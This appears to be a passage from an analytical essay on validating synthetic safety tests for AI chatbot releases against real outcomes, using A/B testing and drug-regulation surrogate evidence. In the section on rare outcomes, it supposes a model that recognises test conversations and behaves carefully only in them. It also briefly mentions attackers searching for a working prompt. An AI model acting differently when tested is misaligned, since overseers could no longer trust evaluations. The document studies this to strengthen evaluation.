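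In the support-agent example, A is 4 + 1² = 5, the covariance is 0.465 and v is 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.047. With a tolerated risk of 10 percent,

s* = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5 / 0.465 = 2.94.

The company would accept changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the test, reject those that lose at least 3.02, and try the rest on real customers. A gain of 2 points on the test predicts an improvement of 0.19 points in the real resolution rate, but with a 19 percent risk of no improvement, so the change needs a trial.

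The rule accepts only 14 percent of changes without a trial and rejects 6 percent. These shares are low because knowing the test result reduces the standard deviation of a change's deployment effect only from 0.30 points to 0.22, even though the test has an R-squared of 0.6, which most developers would welcome.

| R-squared | Standard error of the test (points) | Accept above (points) | Accepted | Rejected |
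|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.18 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.36 | 18% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% |

Raising R-squared requires a better test, but a developer can reduce noise by running more test cases. Halving the standard error from 1 point to 0.5 takes about four times as many cases and raises the share of changes settled without a trial from about 20 to 27 percent.

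The threshold also depends on how good the team's ideas usually are. If the average change lowered the resolution rate by 0.05 points instead of raising it by that much, the threshold for acceptance would rise from 2.94 to 4.02. Many teams have a modest success rate. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12 percent of the company's A/B tests end in a positive result that it ships, and recommends using evals to choose what to A/B test.

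Safety decisions often concern a change made for another reason, such as switching to a cheaper model, and the developer wants to know only that it does no serious damage. In that case, the developer can choose the largest acceptable loss, d, and replace μ_Y with μ_Y + d in the formula. A company willing to risk a loss of up to 0.3 points in the resolution rate could accept a change that scored up to 0.28 points worse on the test.

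### The cost of estimating the rule

The developer can only estimate the averages and variances in the formula. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs of each size, fitted a rule to each log, and calculated how often the changes that the rule accepted would fail to help. The simulations used a true R-squared of 0.6 and a tolerated risk of 5 percent.

| Past changes in the log | Average failure rate among accepted changes | Logs whose rule exceeded 5% |
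|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The averages are below 5 percent because the limit applies at the threshold, and changes that clear the threshold by more are safer. But a developer has only one log and can't tell whether it produced a rule as bad as the worst one, which had a failure rate of 16.8 percent. Aiming for a stricter limit than necessary is a simple precaution. Developers can also use up the safety margin themselves by revising a change until it just clears the threshold.

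A larger log doesn't help if the model is wrong. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group in which the test predicted the outcome poorly. The estimated R-squared was about right (0.34 against a true 0.33), but 26 percent of accepted changes failed to help, compared with an intended maximum of 10 percent. Correlated errors in the two estimates had a smaller effect. A correlation of 0.5 made the test look almost perfect but raised the failure rate only to 11.6 percent.

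A team can also apply several candidate rules to past experiments and compare the results, a check that relies less on the normal distribution. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did this with 123 A/B tests, estimating the total gain each rule would have produced. The company then adopted the new metric that performed best.

### Results on real changes

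Schultzberg tried the full procedure on headline experiments from Upworthy, whose data Persson and colleagues used to test their calibration. He kept one pair of headlines from each of 183 experiments and treated switching from one headline to the other as the intervention. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it described what readers would get. The outcome was the change in the click rate.

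Both measurements were precise, with a reliability of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. But the R-squared after correction for noise was only 0.023. At a tolerated risk of 10 percent, the fitted rule required a gain of at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to trial.

The result is unsurprising, because the test measured informativeness and the outcome was clicks, which a headline can attract by withholding the point. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that a precise test can still be useless for a particular decision. Accepting none of the changes was sensible, but it means the experiment can't show how accurate the rule's acceptances would be. He also sorted the changes into ten classes by type of headline, but each class had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to show whether the test worked for any one type.

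Researchers at Meta have better evidence from a working product. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, they fixed a scoring formula in advance and compared its predictions with 113 later comparisons from eight A/B experiments on an AI assistant. The formula predicted a clear rise or fall in user engagement 75 times. It was right 58 times, and the experiment showed no clear effect in the other 17 cases. The formula never got the direction wrong, while the raw classifier score behind it got the direction wrong 31 times.

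Nearly all of that improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability levels, where the raw score pointed the wrong way and the formula corrected for that difference. Within the same level, the formula was right in 25 of 42 predictions and the raw score in 23 of 40. The formula therefore adds little for a developer judging a small fine-tuning, which stays within one level. The researchers recommend their score for deciding which changes to test first, but they still base launches on experiments. Engagement also doesn't measure safety, since users may happily keep talking to a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

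Even early results from real users are an imperfect basis for a decision. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) predicted two-month outcomes at Netflix from the first two weeks of the same outcome. The predicted and actual results led to the same conclusion about 95 percent of the time. But only 79 percent of the versions that the prediction would have launched had a clearly positive effect after two months, and it missed 35 percent of the versions with a clearly positive effect. No launch would have had a clearly negative effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are still worthwhile because a company could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53 percent more tests. That works for missed improvements, but more tests wouldn't undo harm from a bad release.

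The A/B test itself can favour the worse version if users ask harder things of the better one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that help people write emails. Both produce a usable first draft 90 percent of the time, but one more often writes an excellent draft, so its users then ask for help with more sensitive messages. It succeeds on 72 percent of second requests, compared with 83 percent for the other model, even though it is at least as good on both easy and difficult requests. Similarly, a better bank chatbot could attract more customers in the middle of a scam and end up with a higher rate of harm per conversation. The paper shows that the offline test and the A/B test will agree if the difference between the models on the same prompts is large enough compared with the shift in what people ask. Reporting results separately for each type of request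 would help reveal the problem.

### Missing outcomes after adoption

Before adopting the rule, the support-agent company ran an A/B test on every change in its log. It now tests only changes with a measured eval effect between −3.02 and +2.94 points. Changes accepted under the rule go straight to all customers, which leaves no group on the old version for comparison. The company can still see the resolution rate fall from one month to the next, but it can't tell whether the latest release or harder customer problems caused the fall.

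Changes accepted on the rule alone therefore provide no evidence about whether accepting them was right. Schultzberg proves that the data from the remaining trials are compatible with any failure rate among the accepted changes, from 0 to 100 percent, so no statistical test on those data can distinguish a rule that works from one that has stopped working.

He simulated a plausible way for this to happen. A team proposes 150 changes per period, and from the seventh period some of them raise the test score without helping users. Once the true eval effect passes 2 points, each further point lowers the resolution rate by 0.08 points. The rule still accepts about 19 changes per period, but 31 percent of them now fail to help, above the guaranteed maximum of 10 percent. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs and raised a false alarm before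 the problem began in 4.7 percent.

Rejected changes produce no outcomes either, and these outcomes are often missing even before anyone adopts a formal rule. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Participants noted that companies stop obviously bad experiments early, so their records contain more evidence about improvements than about damage. Anyone who uses such a record to predict damage has to assume that the surrogate predicts damage as well as it predicts improvements.

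### Audit experiments

The remedy is to randomly pick some of the changes that the rule would accept and run an A/B test on each of them anyway. Schultzberg calls these audit experiments. An audit needn't delay a release, because most customers can receive the new version while a small group stays on the old one. Random selection makes the audited changes representative of all accepted ones, which wouldn't be true if staff audited only the changes that worried them.

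The rule also predicts what the audits should find. In the support-agent example, accepted changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all changes. Noise and ordinary variation between changes make individual audits differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Averaged over ten audits, the difference has a standard error of about 0.12 points. If accepted changes had stopped helping altogether, the average result would fall short of the prediction by more than three standard errors. A company that considers 200 changes a year would accept about 27, and would need to audit about 40 percent of those to complete ten audits.

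Schultzberg used the same 40 percent rate in his simulation. The audits exposed the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four periods after it began, and the company then went back to testing every change. This reduced the number of accepted changes that failed to help from 59 per run to 23. When the company used the audit results only to refit the rule, without testing for a break, the number was 31. Refitting couldn't solve the problem because, after the break, changes had at least a 21 percent risk of failure at every test score.

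Audits may also have to run for a long time. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users saw a feed with fewer quality controls, including those against clickbait. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The workshop participants thought such reversals were rare, but more likely when quality controls change. Many safety measures are changes to quality controls. The participants agreed that validating a surrogate for long-term outcomes requires at least some long experiments.

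### When the outcome is harm

Auditing a support agent's resolution rate inconveniences a few customers. If the audit measures harm instead, some customers will receive harmful answers that they would have avoided had they been in the other group.

An audit of an accepted change is the easiest kind to justify. Customers receive either yesterday's version or one the company was about to release to everyone, so the audit exposes nobody to a risk the company wasn't already prepared to take. If the new version is safer, though, customers kept on the old one will receive more harmful answers than they would have after a full release. Suppose the effects of the bank's changes, which have a spread of 0.05 percentage points, follow the same pattern as in the support-agent example when scaled to that spread. Accepted changes would then lower the rate of harmful answers by about 0.06 points on average.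 Ten audits with 28,000 conversations per version would keep 280,000 conversations on the old chatbot, resulting in about 180 more harmful answers than the new one would have given. By comparison, one mistaken release that raised the rate by 0.05 points would cause 5,000 more harmful answers over 10 million conversations.

The bank can reduce this drawback by keeping the old-version group small and checking more conversations with the new version to compensate. It should also decide beforehand what result would end the audit early. The customers on the old version may turn out to be better off, as the placebo patients were in CAST.

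Removing a protection that already works is harder to defend, because the company expects the experimental group to be worse off. Platforms still do it. Facebook has applied fewer quality controls for some users, and Meta exempts a small share of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. The information may be valuable, but the people who see the content bear the risk, and platforms don't usually ask for their consent to each experiment, as researchers do in drug trials.

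Auditing rejected changes raises the same objection. It would show whether the rule discards good changes, but only by giving customers a version the company expects to be more harmful. For a safety outcome, it is usually better to accept losing some good changes. The bank could instead have a rejected version draft replies to real conversations without sending them, and ask people to label the drafts. This would measure how often the version writes harmful answers, but not what customers would do after reading them.

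For the most severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, no developer could run an A/B test on the outcome itself, so there can be no log of deployment effects to fit a release threshold to. The trial of novices in a laboratory randomised access to AI models but used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. Its results give a developer a second surrogate, closer to the outcome than a written test, but the developer still has to judge how performance on the stand-ins relates to real harm.

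## What evidence should be required before relying on a synthetic test

Drug regulators routinely decide whether to trust a surrogate before anyone has established how well it predicts the outcome. Under US law, a surrogate endpoint that is known to predict clinical benefit can support traditional approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it, such as complete response in breast cancer, can support accelerated approval.

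The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists each accepted surrogate with a disease, a patient population and a type of drug. The FDA accepts blood pressure for hypertension drugs of any mechanism, but LDL cholesterol only for drugs that lower lipids. It accepts bone density in men with osteoporosis only after the treatment has been shown to reduce spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. A developer could copy this approach by measuring real harm in a chatbot's first language, then accepting a synthetic test for later languages. The FDA leaves a surrogate out of the table if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit.

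### Confirmation after approval

The FDA's drug centre had granted 333 accelerated approvals by the end of June 2025, according to the agency's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond report in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) that half of those granted between 1992 and 2021 became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years.

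The cancer drug Avastin is the usual example of accelerated approval working. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, partly because the treatment killed some patients, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. A surrogate chosen to predict benefit does not detect that kind of harm.

Confirmatory trials often ran late. In 2022, 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and for 35 of them the trials were past their original completion dates. Congress then let the FDA require a trial to be under way at approval, made companies report progress every 180 days and sped up withdrawals. Six cancer approvals were withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have been withdrawn since.

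Many confirmatory trials measure another surrogate, AJMC reports. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a finding about cancer drugs that gained accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for delaying disease progression and later won full approval. A third of them had not improved survival or quality of life. AI developers could easily create the same problem by confirming one generated test with another.

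Regulators can also waive their own thresholds. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key staff thought a drug would have to restore dystrophin to at least 10 percent of its normal level to be reasonably likely to help, but levels in the trials were below 1 percent. The company has yet to produce the confirmatory data, and in November 2025 its trials of two similar drugs found no significant difference from placebo in patients' ability to climb stairs.

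### A numerical standard

Germany's IQWiG is stricter. Its *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) requires the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome to have a confidence interval whose lower end is at least 0.85. If the correlation falls short, a company can still use the surrogate threshold effect if the drug's effect on the surrogate is large enough. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, German agencies will consider results on a surrogate that meets neither condition, but won't treat them as proof of added benefit.

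Even if we ignore the noise in each trial, a test with an observed correlation of 0.95 needs about 15 trials to meet the first condition, and one with a correlation of 0.90 needs about 85. The invented support agent's test has an R-squared of 0.6, which is a correlation of only 0.77, so it would fail no matter how many trials the log contained. The second condition would still let the company accept some changes, but using a 95 percent prediction interval raises the threshold from 2.94 points to about 4.5, which only 4 percent of changes reach.

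Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated how often a good surrogate would pass validation. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and a drug that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30 percent, the threshold method validated the surrogate only about 40 percent of the time. The correlation method did worse in every scenario. Both researchers work for Boehringer Ingelheim, a drug company that would benefit from the looser rules they suggest. But the problem their simulation describes is real. Under strict standards, people will go without useful surrogates because too few trials exist to validate them.

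### How many accepted surrogates meet a high standard

Most surrogates in use have much weaker support than IQWiG asks for. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) is a systematic review of surrogates in the FDA's table for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of the 37 surrogates, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis relating treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on any clinical outcome. Few of the rest had high-strength evidence, according to Emory University's summary.

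Cancer surrogates have been studied more, and the results are discouraging. *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* examined 15 FDA analyses published between 2005 and 2022 and found a strong correlation in only one. Manyara and colleagues cite a review in which 52 percent of the surrogates used in cancer trials had a trial-level correlation with overall survival of 0.7 or less, and only 23 percent reached 0.85.

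A surrogate can be good even without a meta-analysis. FDA officials say they also consider mechanism, laboratory models and the agency's own analyses of trial data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*. But outsiders can't easily judge that evidence, and the Federation wants the FDA to state how strong it is for each surrogate.

### When weaker evidence is enough

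Waiting for better evidence can also cause deaths. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval had given 911,000 patients a total of about 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. The average gain was roughly three and a half months per patient, with large gains for some and none for others.

A safety fix for a chatbot already in use raises the same question. Suppose the bank has a fix with an 80 percent chance of lowering the rate of harmful answers by 0.06 percentage points and a 20 percent chance of raising it by 0.10. The chatbot has a million conversations a month, and an A/B test would settle the matter in one month. If we ignore the customers held back for the test, these are the expected results over a year:

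| Policy | Harmful answers avoided |
|---|---|
| Test first, then release only if the fix works | 5,280 |
| Release now, test for a month, withdraw if it fails | 5,560 |
| Release now and never test | 3,360 |

Early release is slightly better, but only because the bank will find out within a month if the release was a mistake. If the chance of success were below 62.5 percent, testing first would be better. The argument also depends on the change being a fix. If the bank wants to switch to a cheaper model, a month's delay costs it money but exposes no customer to extra harm. The FDA similarly reserves accelerated approval for serious conditions.

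### What a safety report should state

Readers can't judge a surrogate if the report doesn't say that it is one. CONSORT-Surrogate, a checklist for reports of finished trials, modifies nine items of an older checklist and adds two. SPIRIT-Surrogate has nine items for trial protocols, which researchers write before they begin. Most of them translate directly to an AI system:

| Item for a drug trial | Equivalent in the bank's safety report |
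|---|---|
| Name the surrogate and the outcome it replaces | Flags in generated conversations, in place of harmful answers to customers |
| Give the reason for using a surrogate | The real effect would take 28,000 conversations per version to measure |
| List other surrogates considered | Every test the bank ran, including those on which the new version did worse |
| Give the evidence of validity, or admit there is none, for this treatment and population | Past changes of the same kind with both effects measured, and the slope, R-squared and prediction intervals |
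| Say whether the sample size allows for the smallest effect that predicts a benefit | The release threshold and the standard error of the test |
| Report each part of a combined outcome | Separate results for fraud, privacy and other harms |
| Say whether the trial could detect harms | Failures the judge doesn't look for, such as a missing fraud warning |
| State plans to verify the result on the real outcome | The size, start date and stopping rule of an A/B test |

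The item on other surrogates is meant to discourage researchers from picking whichever measurement looks best. It matters even more for a developer, who can run dozens of tests in an afternoon. Another item covers whether participants knew that the trial would measure a surrogate. The guideline writers found no published trial that reported this well, so they adapted an example.

These checklists govern disclosure and don't set a standard of evidence. A company could complete every item, admit that its surrogate has no validation and still comply. To be useful for a release decision, the report also needs a claim specific enough to be wrong. For the bank, that claim might have four parts:

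- **Context of use:** the test supports decisions to release updates of the customer-support chatbot to retail customers in one country.
- **Intervention class:** it covers fine-tunings of the current base model on staff-written examples, with eval effects in the range already seen.
- **Evidence level:** the bank has measured both effects for 40 such changes.
- **Conditions that void the claim:** the bank changes the base model, the judge or the training method, trains on conversations from the test's own generator, sees a marked rise in evaluation awareness, or gets audit experiments that contradict the predictions.

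Weir and Taylor describe a three-level hierarchy that could standardise the third part. The lowest level is biological plausibility, the middle is an association among patients, and the highest is a trial-level association. For an AI system, a sensible argument that the prompts resemble real risks would meet the lowest level. A correlation across models, however high, would meet only the middle level. Only a log of paired effects would meet the highest level, and evidence from a different class of change might not qualify.

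Current safety benchmarks fall well short of this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that only 72 specified their blind spots and 166 used pass or fail rates as their main or only metric. Yu and colleagues want developers to call such a rate an observed frequency, not a probability of harm, because it doesn't measure how often real users create the situation being tested. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the estimate includes how often those situations arise. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) offers policymakers a simpler check, which is to ask what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

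### Simulated tests of automated driving

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers submit simulated tests if they can show that the simulation is credible. They must document what the simulation software can do, how accurate and correct it is, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the driving system and operating conditions. United Nations guidelines use the same criteria and also combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service.

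The manufacturer keeps a record of software versions and data sources, checks the code for errors, and tests how sensitive the results are to uncertain inputs. It then runs the same scenarios in simulation and with a physical vehicle, and checks whether the two sets of results agree within accuracy limits. If simulated stopping distances are within 1 metre of those on the track, a simulated stop 3 metres short of a pedestrian is decent evidence of safety in that scenario, but a stop half a metre short is not.

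This comparison checks the level of a result but doesn't directly show that the simulation predicts the effect of a change. That gap would be serious in medicine. It is less serious for braking, because tyres and road surfaces obey the same physics after a software update, so a manufacturer can reuse the simulator for many versions of the driving software. The simulated pedestrians and other drivers are less reliable, since real ones may react differently to a new driving style.

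A chatbot test consists almost entirely of that weaker part. The developer can still keep version records, run a sensitivity analysis and state the limits of validity, but has nothing like the laws of motion to justify assuming that a successful comparison for one version will hold for the next.

### Outcomes too rare or too grave to observe

Suppose the bank runs a million independent test conversations and finds no catastrophic answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of conversations. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

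p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a million conversations produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a year could still give 30 catastrophic answers annually. To lower the limit to one in 100 million, the bank would need 300 million conversations without a failure.

Even the limit of three per million holds only if the test is nearly perfect. If the judge catches only half of the catastrophic answers, the limit doubles to six. If the model recognises 99 percent of the conversations as tests and is always careful in those, only 10,000 conversations show how it treats customers, and the limit rises to 300 per million. Repeated storylines raise it further because the conversations are no longer independent. And the limit applies only to conversations like those in the test.

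Trial-level validation is also impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. The trial-level R-squared divides by the variance of the deployment effects. If every past change has led to zero catastrophes, the observed variance and covariance are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The test's ability to predict the catastrophe is therefore unknown rather than low, and more releases without a catastrophe wouldn't change that.

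Medicine has a procedure for outcomes that nobody can ethically produce. Researchers can't expose volunteers to anthrax, so under the FDA's Animal Rule they show that a vaccine protects animals. The FDA's table lists an antibody response as the surrogate for an anthrax vaccine under this rule. The rule requires a reasonably good understanding of how the disease causes harm and how the product prevents it. It usually also requires an effect in more than one species, on an outcome clearly related to the benefit sought in people. Researchers still test the product's safety in humans.

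The nearest AI equivalent combines stress tests with an argument about mechanism. A stress test concentrates on the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to turn up. Let w be the share of real conversations in which the situation arises, r the failure rate in those conversations and r′ the rate in all others. The overall rate is

wr + (1 − w)r′.

If 3,000 independent attempts produce no failures, r is at most about one in 1,000. If the situation arises in at most one conversation in 10,000, then it contributes at most one catastrophe per 10 million conversations. This limit is much tighter than a million ordinary conversations could give. But the limit depends on knowing w, and the test doesn't measure r′, which covers every dangerous situation the developer didn't think of.

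The calculation also fails against a determined attacker, who can try thousands of prompts and reuse the one that works. The average failure rate then matters less than whether any successful attack exists. A stress test can find such an attack but can't prove that none exists.

An argument based on how a system is built can provide more assurance than any number of test conversations. If a bank's chatbot has no access to the payment system, it can't transfer anyone's money, whatever it writes. That argument covers only one route to harm, however, and a customer could still follow bad advice. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is less secure, because a better prompt or further training might bring the ability out.

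Developers often add a separate filter and multiply its failure rate by the model's, which is valid only if the two fail independently. Suppose the model fails on one in 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter misses one harmful answer in 100. Both fail on one request in 100,000 if the failures are independent, but on one in 2,000 if the filter also fails on half the prompts that defeat the model. Developers can check for this overlap by running the filter on the model's actual failures, provided they have found enough of them.

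### A staged procedure for healthcare models

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, May 2026) applies some of these ideas to medical chatbots. It proposes separating two kinds of assumption. Task assumptions concern whether test conversations resemble real ones, and researchers can check them with conversation data alone. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, and checking them requires a behavioural study or a randomised trial.

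Raman and colleagues illustrate this with a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public consulted language models about described illnesses. The models identified the condition 95 percent of the time when given a doctor's full description, 83 percent when given a single message written by a participant, and 64 percent after a conversation over several turns. The participants got the right answer 34 percent of the time, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 points of the gap to task assumptions and the other 30 to outcome assumptions. How the 31 points are split between the single message and the conversation depends on the order of the steps, and they don't expect the numbers to hold elsewhere.

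Their procedure has five stages:

1. Compare the benchmark's documented assumptions with the planned use. Raman and colleagues propose a standard form for this, the BenchmarkCard.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations.
3. Measure how much performance falls on them, and improve the model if it falls too far.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance and by how much evidence already exists.
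5. Test the most important ones with people.

The order is sensible, because cheap checks can eliminate a bad model before any patient enters a trial. But the third stage is less rigorous than it looks. Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that it costs too much by saying a few samples from real use are enough. With 100 real conversations and a success rate of 70 percent, the standard error is 4.6 points, so a developer would miss a 10-point drop about four times in ten. A small study therefore makes it easier for an assumption to pass, as it does with the Prentice criteria.

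Passing all five stages also validates only one model at one time. The paper suggests that practitioners can safely deploy once the remaining gap is small, but the next fine-tuning could widen it again. It also argues that better models will not make this validation unnecessary, because high-stakes uses need proper evaluation at any level of capability. The trial supports this argument, since a model that was right 95 percent of the time on its own gave its users no measurable advantage.

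### Fast-changing models and short records

Critics can fairly object that medical standards assume a stable product. A drug remains the same molecule throughout the 3.2 years that confirmation typically takes, but OpenAI's replay study covered four successive ChatGPT models in about eight months. A model tested on the medical timetable would probably be out of use before the trial ended.

Most of that delay, however, comes from waiting for patients to relapse or die, whereas a harmful answer appears within seconds. A busy service can complete an A/B test in days or weeks. Frequent releases also add entries to a log faster, as long as the changes are similar enough to group together. The objection is much stronger for slow outcomes, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because the model may be replaced before the harm appears.

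The shortage of past interventions is a harder problem. Buch and Schönstein found that five large drug trials were not enough, and a developer using a new training method has no comparable changes at all. Lowering the required correlation wouldn't help, because there is no data from which to calculate one. The developer can instead limit what it does on the basis of weak evidence. A test supported only by plausibility could justify giving the new version to 1 percent of customers, with an A/B test running from the first day and a withdrawal rule fixed in advance. The result would be the first entry in the new log. For a harm too grave to risk even on that 1 percent, the developer has only the stress tests, the mechanism and the bounds to go on, and should say in its report that the test has never predicted that outcome.
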